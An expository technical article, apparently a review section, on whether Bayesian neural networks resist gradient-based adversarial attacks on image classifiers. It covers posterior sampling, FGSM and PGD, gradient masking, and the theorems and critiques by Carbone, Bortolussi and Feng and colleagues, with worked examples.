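# Gradient-based adversarial robustness of Bayesian neural networks and gradient masking

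## Bayesian neural networks, gradient attacks and gradient masking

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed weights, and it predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from that distribution. Researchers disagree about whether this averaging also protects it against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that in an idealised limit the gradients that attackers follow average to zero. They also reported that BNNs trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, kept accuracies of 93.6% to 97.0% under attack. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, corrected what they identified as errors in the code for those experiments and measured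 accuracies of 2.19% and 0.07% for the same kinds of network under a standard attack. They do not contest the theorem, but they attribute the earlier accuracies to errors in the attack code and to gradient masking, in which the gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist close to the original input.

### Prior, posterior and predictive mean

An ordinary network computes a function $f(x, w)$ of an input $x$ and a long vector of weights $w$, and training adjusts $w$ until the loss on the data is low. The Bayesian treatment starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that states how plausible each setting of the weights is before anyone has looked at the data. A common choice is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for every weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ then measures how well the network with weights $w$ accounts for the training data $D$, and Bayes'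 theorem multiplies likelihood and prior:

$$p(w \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid w)\, p(w).$$

The left-hand side is the posterior. It concentrates on weights that fit the data and are not very improbable under the prior. In a large network, many different weight settings meet both conditions. Carbone and colleagues point out that ordinary training amounts to replacing the whole posterior with a point mass at its peak.

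A BNN's output is an average over the posterior, which in practice means an average over a finite number $n$ of sampled networks:

$$\bar f(x) \;=\; \int f(x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, w_i), \qquad w_i \sim p(w \mid D).$$

For a classifier, $f$ is a list of class probabilities and $\bar f$ is the predictive mean. Suppose three sampled networks give the label "7" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The predictive mean is 0.6, so the BNN predicts "7", but with less confidence than two of the three networks. An attacker therefore has to change the average, and changing one network's prediction may not be enough.

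### How to draw networks from the posterior

Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly, because the outputs depend non-linearly on the weights. Everything in this dispute therefore relies on approximations, which vary considerably in quality.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most faithful of them. Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, traces its use in statistics to his own work on neural networks in the 1990s. HMC treats the weight vector as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height at $w$ is $-\log p(w \mid D)$, so probable weights lie in the valleys. Each iteration gives the particle a new random momentum and simulates its motion in small steps. The simulation uses the leapfrog scheme, which alternates half-step updates of the momentum with full-step updates of the weights (*Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, 2022). Because discrete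 steps introduce error, the algorithm accepts the new weights at the end of each iteration with probability $\min(1, e^{-(H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}})})$, where $H$ is the total energy, and otherwise keeps the old ones.

Because the particle travels some distance in a persistent direction, HMC explores far faster than a random walk, and in the long run its samples come from the true posterior. But it requires a lot of computation. According to *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), a single sample for a modern network can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and that paper's experiments ran on hundreds of specialised chips. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights, though Carbone and colleagues used HMC on a network with about 1.8 million. Convergence to the true posterior is also guaranteed only in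 the long run. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) stresses that HMC is a local sampler, which covers one valley well but seldom crosses a high ridge into the next. A run of practical length can therefore miss whole regions of the posterior.

Variational inference (VI) gives up exactness for speed. The user picks a family of simple distributions $q(w)$ and searches it for the member closest to the posterior, which comes to maximising

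$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The first term rewards fit to the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. In the common mean-field version, each weight has an independent Gaussian, with a mean and a variance that ordinary gradient descent can learn from small batches of data. Sampling from these Gaussians is trivial, but they leave out any dependence between weights and so miss much of the posterior's shape. More computing time does not fix this, because the method cannot reach the true posterior unless that posterior belongs to the chosen family.

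Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Ordinary dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, and engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so that each pass through the network drops a different random subset, and treats the passes as if they were samples from a posterior. Feng and colleagues class it as a particularly simple form of variational inference. It needs hardly any change to existing code, but its samples differ only in which units are dropped, so it can represent only a very narrow family of distributions.

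### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An attacker starts from an input $x$ with true label $y$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y).$$

The constraint limits the change in each pixel to at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. On that scale, Carbone and colleagues reported their attack accuracies at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, while Feng and colleagues used 0.3 in their own tests on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.03, for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack depends on the budget, so figures measured at different budgets are not directly comparable.

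Such small changes can matter because an image has so many pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose every weight has magnitude 0.1 and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. If the attacker shifts each pixel by the full 0.1 in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the contributions add up and the output moves by $784 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 7.84$. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most contributions cancel and the output typically moves by about 0.28. Knowing the right signs, which the gradient supplies, therefore makes a perturbation of the same size about 28 times as effective.

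Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step of full size:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

With a maximum change of 0.25 per pixel, the fast gradient sign method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier on MNIST to 99.9%. The method uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so a component of one billionth changes its pixel as much as a component of ten, and only a component of exactly zero leaves its pixel unchanged.

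Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones of size $\alpha$, and computes the gradient anew after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips every pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Since PGD can adjust its direction as the gradient changes, it should do at least as well as FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only loss gradients would do much better. However, their evidence came from networks with informative gradients, and they acknowledged that there might be isolated points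 of much higher loss that gradient methods do not find.

Results also depend on what the attacker knows. Both sides of the dispute assume a white-box attacker, who has the architecture and the weights. For a BNN, this attacker can sample from the posterior but cannot foresee which samples the defender will draw for a prediction. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A BNN predicts the class with the highest predictive mean.

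Robust accuracy measured with one attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack within the same budget. A low figure shows that the model is vulnerable, because the adversarial examples can be inspected, but a high figure may reflect either a strong model or a poor attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

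### The data manifold

The theorem concerns the shape of the data as well as the network. Most possible arrangements of 784 grey values look like static, and images of digits occupy only a thin part of the space. When the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce is smooth, mathematicians call it the data manifold. It often has far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

A two-dimensional example shows the consequences. Let inputs have coordinates $(x_1, x_2)$, and let all data lie on the horizontal axis, $x_2 = 0$. The correct label is A when $x_1$ is positive and B when it is negative. The tangent direction runs along the axis, and the normal direction is perpendicular to it. Training examples constrain a network only along the axis. A network with the score $x_1 + 5x_2$ (positive for A, negative for B) classifies all the data correctly, and so does a network with any other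 coefficient on $x_2$, such as $x_1 - 5x_2$.

Both networks score the point $(1, 0)$ at 1. An attack that lowers $x_2$ by 0.3 moves the input off the line and reduces the first network's score to $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. Its prediction flips to B, even though $x_1$, the coordinate that determines the label, has not changed. The same step raises the second network's score to 2.5. The average of the two scores is $x_1$, which does not depend on $x_2$ because the components of the gradients normal to the line, $+5$ and $-5$, cancel. Carbone and colleagues prove that this sort of cancellation occurs over a whole posterior, in the limit of unlimited data and very large networks.

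For images of digits, tangent directions correspond to changes such as a thicker stroke or a different slant, which turn one plausible digit into another. Adding faint speckle across the image moves it in normal directions, where the training data do not constrain the network.

### Gaussian processes and very wide networks

Proving exact statements about an average over a posterior requires a posterior with a formula. Very wide BNNs have one because they become Gaussian processes in the limit of infinite width.

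A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Choose any finite set of inputs, and the values that the random function takes at those inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, often zero, and a kernel $K(x, x')$ determine the process completely. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and at $x'$. If it is large for nearby inputs and falls off with distance, the process favours smooth functions, and a training example influences predictions mostly in its own neighbourhood. After training on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with real-valued targets $y = (y_1, \dots, y_N)$ and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean is

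$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad a = \big(K(X, X) + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1} y,$$

where $K(X, X)$ is the table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. The new input $x$ enters only through the kernel, so anyone who can differentiate the kernel can write down the gradient of the average prediction without sampling a single network.

Radford Neal established the link between this object and neural networks in 1996, for networks with one hidden layer. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, build the later version of the theorem on it. The argument is an application of the central limit theorem. Before training, the output of such a network is a bias plus a sum over its $n_1$ hidden units:

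$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n_1} v_j\, \phi\big(h_j(x)\big).$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the input to unit $j$, $\phi$ is the activation function, and $v_j$ is the unit's outgoing weight. The prior draws the weights of every unit independently from the same distributions, so the terms of the sum are independent random quantities with identical distributions. It also gives each $v_j$ a variance of $\sigma_w^2 / n_1$, which shrinks as the layer grows and keeps the total finite. A sum of many small independent terms tends towards a Gaussian. The reasoning applies to several inputs at once, and joint Gaussian behaviour at every finite set of inputs is the definition of a GP. Its kernel follows from the same sum:

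$$K(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(h(x))\,\phi(h(x'))\big],$$

with $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the bias.

Similar results hold for deeper and for convolutional networks, provided that the layer widths go to infinity in a suitable way. The wide network's posterior also converges to the GP posterior, which lets Bortolussi and colleagues apply a calculation about kernels to BNNs. Networks that can be trained in practice have finite width, and we cannot tell from the limit alone how far they are from it.

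### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD can fail against a model either because no adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation size or because the gradient does not lead to the examples that exist. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) gave the name gradient masking to defences that construct a model without useful gradients, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier.

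An easy way to mask a vulnerable classifier's gradient is to round its output probabilities to the nearest tenth. The output is then constant almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and gives FGSM and PGD no direction in which to perturb the input. Yet the rounding changes hardly any labels, and nearly all the adversarial examples of the original classifier still work. Papernot and colleagues saw that an attacker can find them without using the masked gradient. Their attacker submits inputs to the target, collects the labels, trains a substitute network on them, uses the substitute's unmasked gradients to compute adversarial examples, and submits those to the target. With 800 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.3, this attack produced misclassification rates of 96.19% on a digit classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

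A zero gradient alone does not establish masking, because a model whose output is constant throughout the perturbation budget also has a zero gradient, and such a model is robust. To prove masking, one must also produce adversarial examples within the budget.

Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design causes gradient masking, which they called obfuscated gradients, and sorted the causes into three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the model contains a non-differentiable step, such as the rounding above, or because the arithmetic is numerically unstable. The attacker can run the model unchanged but replace the problematic step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Stochastic gradients come from models that behave randomly at prediction time. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back into itself many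 times, so that the gradient becomes a product of many factors and shrinks to nothing or grows without bound. The attacker can bypass this loop with a change of variables. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, seven depended on one of these effects, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack that outperforms an iterative one.

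*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) later added label smoothing to the list of causes. Label smoothing trains a network towards softened targets, such as 0.9 instead of 1, and can mask gradients even when none of the other three causes is present.

BNNs are random models, so the stochastic kind concerns them most directly. In the plane example, an attacker who samples only the network $x_1 + 5x_2$ will lower $x_2$, and for every sampled network with the opposite slope that step makes the correct answer safer. An attack computed on a single draw can fail for this reason alone, whatever the true robustness of the average. Athalye and colleagues recommend an attack on the expected output, with a gradient averaged over many draws at every step, a technique known as Expectation over Transformation. It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

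$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_w\big[f(x, w)\big] = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\nabla_x f(x, w)\big].$$

Feng and colleagues averaged over 10 posterior samples per step in their own attacks, and Carbone and colleagues over 250.

That identity covers the network's output. The attacker, however, wants to raise a loss, and a loss is usually not a linear function of the output, so it matters whether one averages before or after applying it. Carbone and colleagues compute the loss gradient of each sampled network and average the results. This average-loss gradient is the quantity in their theorem. Feng and colleagues average the class probabilities first and then differentiate the loss of that average, which gives the predictive-loss gradient. Write $p_i$ for the probability that network $i$ gives the true class, and $\bar p$ for the mean of these. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, the two are

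$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\nabla_x\, p_i}{p_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\nabla_x\, p_i}{\bar p}.$$

The average-loss gradient, on the left, gives a network with $p_i = 0.01$ ninety times the weight of a network with $p_i = 0.9$. Most of the attacker's effort therefore goes to networks that already answer wrongly, where there is little left to gain, instead of to those that keep the averaged prediction correct.

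## The theoretical case that posterior averaging cancels attack gradients

Early theory of BNN robustness focused on uncertainty. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) argued that an attacker cannot find a confident mistake if the model is confident only near its training data. Carbone and colleagues (2020) instead studied the gradient of the averaged prediction. They argued that it vanishes because the networks in the posterior have opposing slopes in directions leading away from the data. One step of that argument had a gap, which the same researchers closed in 2022 with a proof about Gaussian processes that used different assumptions.

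### Gal and Smith's conditions

Gal and Smith consider a two-class classifier whose output $p$, the probability of class 1, varies continuously with the input. They count a prediction as confident if $p$ is above $1-\tau$ or below $\tau$, where $\tau$ is a small threshold such as 0.1. Under their definition, one kind of adversarial example is an input far from all training data that the model still classifies confidently, such as a patch of static that it labels "7". The other is a confidently classified input altered slightly so that the model confidently assigns it to the other class.

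They require the model to share the symmetries of the data. For example, shifting a handwritten 7 by one pixel leaves it a 7, so the model's output should not change. They also require each network in the posterior to give every training point its correct label with probability 1. Each network then correctly classifies every input produced by applying one of these symmetries to a training point. They illustrate this with a dataset of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one sphere per class. Justin Gilmer and colleagues had trained an ordinary network on 50 million points from these spheres and still found adversarial examples on them. A network whose output cannot change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify both spheres perfectly.

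They also require uncertainty to rise quickly away from the data. Their measure is the mutual information between the weights and the label,

$$I(x) \;=\; H\big[\bar p(x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[H\big[p(x,w)\big]\Big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a prediction, $\bar p$ is the predictive mean and $p(x,w)$ is the output of a single network. It is large when the networks are individually confident and disagree. If half of them give class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the mutual information is about 0.64. If all of them give 0.5, it is zero, because then the networks agree that the input is ambiguous.

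The proof has two cases. By continuity, every training point and every transformed copy of one is surrounded by a ball in which the averaged prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all these balls, Gal and Smith require $I(x)$ to exceed $H(\tau)$, the entropy of a prediction exactly at the threshold (about 0.33 for $\tau = 0.1$). The entropy of the averaged prediction is never smaller than $I(x)$, so $\bar p$ must lie between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. Inputs inside a ball therefore get the right label and inputs outside get no confident label, so neither kind is adversarial by the definition.

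This guarantee is weaker than high robust accuracy. Suppose an attack moves the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.3. The predicted label changes, which lowers robust accuracy, but Gal and Smith do not count the input as adversarial because the new prediction is not confident. Their result protects a user who rejects uncertain predictions. They need the symmetries because a BNN without rotation invariance would have no adversarial examples on the spheres only because it would be unsure about nearly every point it had not seen.

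Nobody knows how to check these conditions for a real network. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that any BNN satisfies the definition, and that the symmetries of real-world data are very hard to specify. Whether uncertainty rises fast enough depends on the architecture, and with some kernels a Gaussian process fails the condition because its uncertainty grows too slowly. The model must also be confident just inside each ball and already uncertain just outside it, which leaves a continuous function no room for a gradual transition. Carbone and colleagues mainly objected that the conditions cannot be tested in practice, since one would have to verify that the architecture respects every symmetry of the data. Their own theorem does not require a list of symmetries, but it instead assumes the limit of unlimited data and network size.

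### From zero loss to opposite gradients

The 2020 theorem applies to what Carbone and colleagues call a fully trained, overparametrised BNN. To show that such a network exists, they rely on work published in 2018 by Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden, among others, on training very wide networks. That work treats training as the gradual movement of a distribution of hidden units. The loss is a convex function of that distribution, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. As the number of units and the amount of data both grow without bound, gradient descent reaches zero loss on the entire data manifold, provided that the units are differentiable, the network can represent the true function, and the input distribution is not degenerate. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches, also reaches zero loss if every batch contains only unseen examples.

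In this limit, all networks in the posterior compute the same function on the manifold and can differ only away from it. The argument then has three steps.

If the loss is zero everywhere on the data manifold, its slope in every tangent direction is also zero, so any remaining gradient is perpendicular to the manifold. If the data filled a whole ball around some input, the loss would be zero throughout the ball and no attack confined to it could succeed. A network in this limit can therefore be vulnerable at an input only if the manifold near that input has fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. Carbone and colleagues point out that the converse does not hold, because a network may be safe at many points of a low-dimensional manifold.

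**For every network, another fits the data identically but has the opposite normal gradient at a given point.** Suppose a network $f$ has a non-zero normal gradient at an input $\hat x$ on the manifold. Carbone and colleagues construct a smooth function $g$ that is zero on the manifold and outside a small ball around $\hat x$, and whose normal gradient at $\hat x$ is $-2$ times that of $f$. The sum $f + g$ then agrees with $f$ on all the data and has the opposite normal gradient at $\hat x$. In the earlier example with data on the horizontal axis, $f$ might be $x_1 + 5x_2$. Adding $-10x_2$, multiplied by a smooth bump that equals 1 at $(1,0)$ and fades to zero nearby, gives a function with the same gradient as $x_1 - 5x_2$ at that point and the same values as $f$ along the whole axis. A network of unlimited size can represent this function with different weights. A different $\hat x$ may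 need a different $g$.

In their later paper, Bortolussi and colleagues prove a broader version of this step. They use the submanifold extension lemma to extend any smooth function on the manifold to the whole space with whatever normal slopes they choose. They combine it with a theorem that wide networks with smooth, bounded, non-constant activation functions can approximate the values and derivatives of any smooth function. For every vector $v$ normal to the manifold at a given input, there are then weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that fit the true function on the manifold and have normal gradients $v$ and $-v$ at that input. Since $v$ can have any length, a single network can learn the true function perfectly and still be arbitrarily sensitive to changes that take an input off the manifold. This is their explanation of why highly accurate ordinary networks are so easy to attack.

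**The opposite gradients cancel in the average.** Two networks that agree on the manifold fit the training data equally well, so they have the same likelihood. If the prior favours neither, Bayes' theorem gives them the same posterior density. Carbone and colleagues assume an uninformative prior, by which they mean a uniform distribution over the weights or a wide Gaussian, and they conclude that at almost every point of the manifold

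$$\big\langle \nabla_x L(x, w) \big\rangle_{p(w \mid D)} = 0,$$

where the angle brackets denote the average over the posterior. They infer that any attack that follows this gradient will be ineffective against a BNN in the limit, although a zero gradient at a point does not by itself determine the prediction some distance away.

### The gap in the averaging step

The difficulty is in the last step, because every network can have a partner without the two having equal influence on the average. A function's share of the posterior depends on both the volume of weight settings that produce it and the density at each of those settings. Suppose the settings that produce $x_1 + 5x_2$ occupy three times the volume of those that produce $x_1 - 5x_2$. Even if both functions fit the data perfectly and the density is the same at every setting, the average slope in the $x_2$ direction is $(3 \times 5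 - 5)/4 = 2.5$. Cancellation requires a pairing that preserves volume, which the local-bump construction does not guarantee.

Bortolussi and colleagues accept this. They write that averaging over an arbitrary distribution of weights is not enough, and that the weights with a given normal gradient must have the same total measure as those with the opposite normal gradient. They also say the earlier paper proved that the partners exist and used this to "conjecture" that the average gradient may vanish, although Carbone and colleagues had presented the whole result as a theorem.

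The 2020 statement has another awkward feature, which comes from its use of the loss at exactly zero. A loss that is never negative has a minimum wherever it equals zero. If it is differentiable there, its gradient is zero in every direction, including the normal ones, and this holds for each network separately. With squared error, for instance, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x \big(f(x) - y\big)^2 = 2\big(f(x) - y\big)\,\nabla_x f(x),$$

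and the factor in front vanishes as soon as the fit is exact. At that point there is nothing left for the averaging to cancel. The argument has more content when one applies it to the gradient of the network's output, which can be large even when the fit is perfect, or to a loss that is small without being zero. Cross-entropy is always in the latter position, because it reaches zero only when the scores are infinite. The pairing idea still works in these cases. Two partners have the same output at the attacked input, so the factor in front is the same for both and their loss gradients remain opposite.

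### The proof through Gaussian processes

Bortolussi and colleagues prove the cancellation for a Gaussian process and then extend the result to very wide BNNs, so they don't have to count weight settings. They released the paper as a preprint in 2022 and published the journal version, with the same theorems, in April 2025.

The main theorem is about a regression problem. A Gaussian process $z$ with zero mean and kernel $K$ is trained on any number of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with real-valued targets and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2 \ge 0$. There are two conditions:

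- The data manifold $M$ is a linear subspace, that is, a flat set through the origin such as a line or a plane.
- For inputs on $M$, the kernel depends only on the inner product of its two inputs, $K(x,x') = g(x \cdot x')$, or only on the distance between them, $K(x,x') = g(\lVert x - x'\rVert^2)$, with $g$ twice differentiable.

The conclusion is that at every point of $M$ the posterior average of the normal gradient of $z$ is zero.

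The proof starts from the posterior mean, $m(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i)$, in which the coefficients $a_i$ contain the targets and the noise but do not depend on $x$. The derivative of a Gaussian process is again a Gaussian process, and its mean is the derivative of the original mean. For a unit vector $v$ at right angles to $M$, the average slope in the direction $v$ is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v \cdot \nabla z(x) \mid D\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \; v \cdot \nabla_x K(x, x_i).$$

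It is enough to show that every term is zero. Because $M$ is a linear subspace, $v$ is at right angles to every vector in it, and in particular $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every training input. For a kernel of inner products, the chain rule then gives

$$v \cdot \nabla_x\, g(x \cdot x_i) = g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0.$$

For a kernel of distances it gives

$$v \cdot \nabla_x\, g\big(\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2\big) = 2\,g'\big(\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2\big)\; v \cdot (x - x_i) = 0,$$

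because the difference between two points of a subspace also lies in the subspace.

Bortolussi and colleagues state the second form of the condition with coordinate differences raised to any power $l > 1$ before they are summed, but the algebra works for a general subspace only when $l = 2$. With $l = 4$, the chain rule produces a sum of terms $v_i (x_i - x_i')^3$, where $i$ runs over coordinates. On the line through $(2,1)$, the normal direction is proportional to $(1,-2)$, and for a difference of $(2,1)$ the sum is proportional to $8 - 2 = 6$ rather than zero. The case $l = 2$ still covers the common distance-based kernels, including the squared exponential, because they use the ordinary squared distance.

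The proof does not use the values of the coefficients $a_i$, so the theorem holds for any dataset size, as Bortolussi and colleagues stress, and would hold even if the labels were wrong. By contrast, the 2020 argument required unlimited data and zero loss on the whole manifold. The newer theorem guarantees less, though, because with a finite dataset the gradient along the manifold need not vanish. An attacker who follows the average gradient can therefore still move along the manifold, through inputs that the data distribution could have produced.

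### Wide networks and classification

The kernel of a very wide, fully connected BNN is not quite of either form. It depends on three quantities: the inner product of the two inputs and the squared length of each, so that $K(x,x') = g(x\cdot x,\; x \cdot x',\; x' \cdot x')$. Writing $D_1 g$ and $D_2 g$ for the derivatives of $g$ with respect to its first two arguments, the slope in the normal direction is

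$$v \cdot \nabla_x K(x,x') = 2\,D_1 g\,(v \cdot x) + D_2 g\,(v \cdot x') = 0.$$

Both inner products are zero when $x$ and $x'$ lie in the subspace. The wide network's posterior converges to that of the Gaussian process, but this does not guarantee that average derivatives also converge. Bortolussi and colleagues therefore assume that taking the normal gradient is a bounded operation. For activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU, the derivative may not exist at some points, so they restate the result with subderivatives.

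They add in a footnote that the result also holds for convolutional networks, whose kernels can weight the products of different pixels differently. This extension needs a further condition on the subspace. On the line through $(1,1)$, the normal direction is proportional to $(1,-1)$, and the ordinary inner product of the two vectors is $1 - 1 = 0$. If the kernel weights the second coordinate twice as heavily as the first, the product becomes $1 - 2 = -1$, and the normal slope no longer has to vanish.

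For classification with labels 0 and 1, the posterior is no longer Gaussian, because the likelihood is not. Its mean still has a convenient form,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z(x) \mid D\big] = K(x, X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[z(X) \mid D\big],$$

where $X$ stands for all the training inputs together. The input $x$ again appears only in the kernel, so the same calculation applies. Here $z$ is a score that the model converts into a class probability afterwards. The theorem covers the average score, whereas an attacker follows the gradient of a loss that depends on the probability.

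Bortolussi and colleagues discuss two limits of the theorem. First, it requires a flat subspace, so that a direction orthogonal to the data at $x$ is orthogonal to every training input. This fails on a curved manifold, but many kernels give weight mostly to training points near $x$, so they consider it reasonable to expect approximate cancellation wherever the manifold is nearly flat around $x$. Second, only the average of the normal gradient vanishes. Its variance in general does not, so the individual networks can remain as vulnerable as before.

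### A reflection argument

A symmetry argument that neither paper uses gives the result more briefly. Let $R$ be the reflection that fixes every point of the subspace $M$ and reverses every direction orthogonal to it, so that it sends $x + tv$ to $x - tv$ for any $x$ in $M$. Reflections preserve lengths and inner products, so a kernel built from them has the same value for $Rx$ and $Rx'$ as for $x$ and $x'$, and before training the random functions $z(x)$ and $z(Rx)$ have the same distribution. The training inputs all lie in $M$, so a function and its mirror image fit the data equally well. The posterior is therefore symmetric too. Any average over it has the same value at $x + tv$ as at $x - tv$, so if the average is smooth in $t$, its slope at $t = 0$ is zero.

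This version yields more than the published theorem because it applies to any quantity averaged over the posterior, including the class probabilities and the loss, whatever the form of the likelihood. Under these conditions, therefore, neither the average-loss gradient nor the predictive-loss gradient has a normal component. This version also closes the gap between the score and the loss.

The symmetry also holds at finite width when the data lie in a linear subspace $M$. In a fully connected network, the input enters only through its products with the first-layer weights. If the prior on those weights is an independent Gaussian with the same variance for each, reflecting all of them across $M$ changes neither the prior nor the network's output on any training input. This reflection provides the volume-preserving pairing that the 2020 argument lacked. The simplest case is a pixel that is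 zero in every training image. The weights attached to it are multiplied by zero on every training image, so their posterior is the same as their prior, which is symmetric about zero. A small BNN therefore has the same exact cancellation as an infinitely wide one, provided that the average is over the true posterior.

The symmetry also arises without Bayesian averaging. Suppose the networks in an ensemble start from independent Gaussian random weights and train by plain gradient descent. Each update to the first layer is a combination of training inputs, so the weights in the normal directions keep their random, symmetrically distributed starting values. Averaged over all possible starting points, the normal gradient of this ensemble is also zero. Carbone and colleagues wrote that the posterior is probably not the only ensemble with the averaging property. They excluded the bootstrap, which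 trains each network on a different random resample of the data, arguing that resampling creates variation along the manifold and not across it. By the symmetry argument, this exclusion is correct when all the resampled networks start from the same initial weights, because the networks then share their normal weights and averaging does not cancel the normal gradient.

### An example with two training points

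A Gaussian process with two training points in the plane shows what the theorem does and does not cover. The kernel is $K(x,x') = \exp(-r^2/2)$, where $r$ is the distance between the inputs. The training points are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, with noise-free targets $+1$ and $-1$ respectively. The data lie on the horizontal axis, so the normal direction is vertical. The predicted class is the sign of the posterior mean.

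The two points are a distance of 2 apart, and the kernel between them is $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. By symmetry their coefficients are $a$ and $-a$, and the requirement that the mean equal 1 at $(1,0)$ gives $a = 1/(1 - e^{-2}) \approx 1.157$. The posterior mean is therefore

$$m(x_1, x_2) = a\, e^{-x_2^2/2}\Big(e^{-(x_1-1)^2/2} - e^{-(x_1+1)^2/2}\Big).$$

Its gradient at $(1,0)$ is $(2a e^{-2},\, 0) \approx (0.313,\, 0)$. The vertical component is exactly zero, as the theorem requires. The horizontal component is nonzero because there are only two training points rather than unlimited data. FGSM on this mean would lower $x_1$, moving the input towards the other class, and leave $x_2$ unchanged.

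If an attacker moves the input vertically by $t$, the mean falls from 1 to $e^{-t^2/2}$, which is about 0.88 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.61 at $t = 1$. The mean stays positive for every $t$, so no purely vertical attack can change the predicted class. This follows from the shape of the kernel. The zero slope at $t = 0$ alone would not guarantee it, since a curve can start flat and fall below zero later.

Unlike the posterior mean, single functions sampled from the posterior usually have a nonzero vertical slope at $(1,0)$. This slope is uncorrelated with the values at the two training points, so it keeps its prior variance, which is 1 for this kernel. A typical sampled function therefore has a vertical slope of about 1, up or down, which is roughly three times the horizontal slope of the mean. At $(1, t)$, the values of the sampled functions have mean $e^{-t^2/2}$ and variance $1 - e^{-t^2}$. At $t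 = 1$, the mean is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.80, so about 22% of the sampled functions predict the wrong class there, while their average still predicts the right one.

The variance also affects an attacker who estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. The vertical component of an average over $n$ sampled gradients has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.32 with 10 samples, as large as the true horizontal component, and 0.06 with 250 samples. Even with 250 samples, FGSM moves $x_2$ by the whole budget in a random direction. In this example, this move slightly lowers the mean but cannot change its sign.

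Carbone and colleagues expected the averaging to give considerable protection in practice when a network is accurate and expressive, and thought that less computationally demanding approximations such as variational inference might protect as well. But they also wrote that the result does not guarantee the safety of BNNs trained on a finite amount of data and offers no defence against other kinds of attack. They had no rigorous way to measure how close a given network is to the ideal case, and could judge it only by experiment.

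## The experimental case that Bayesian neural networks resist attack

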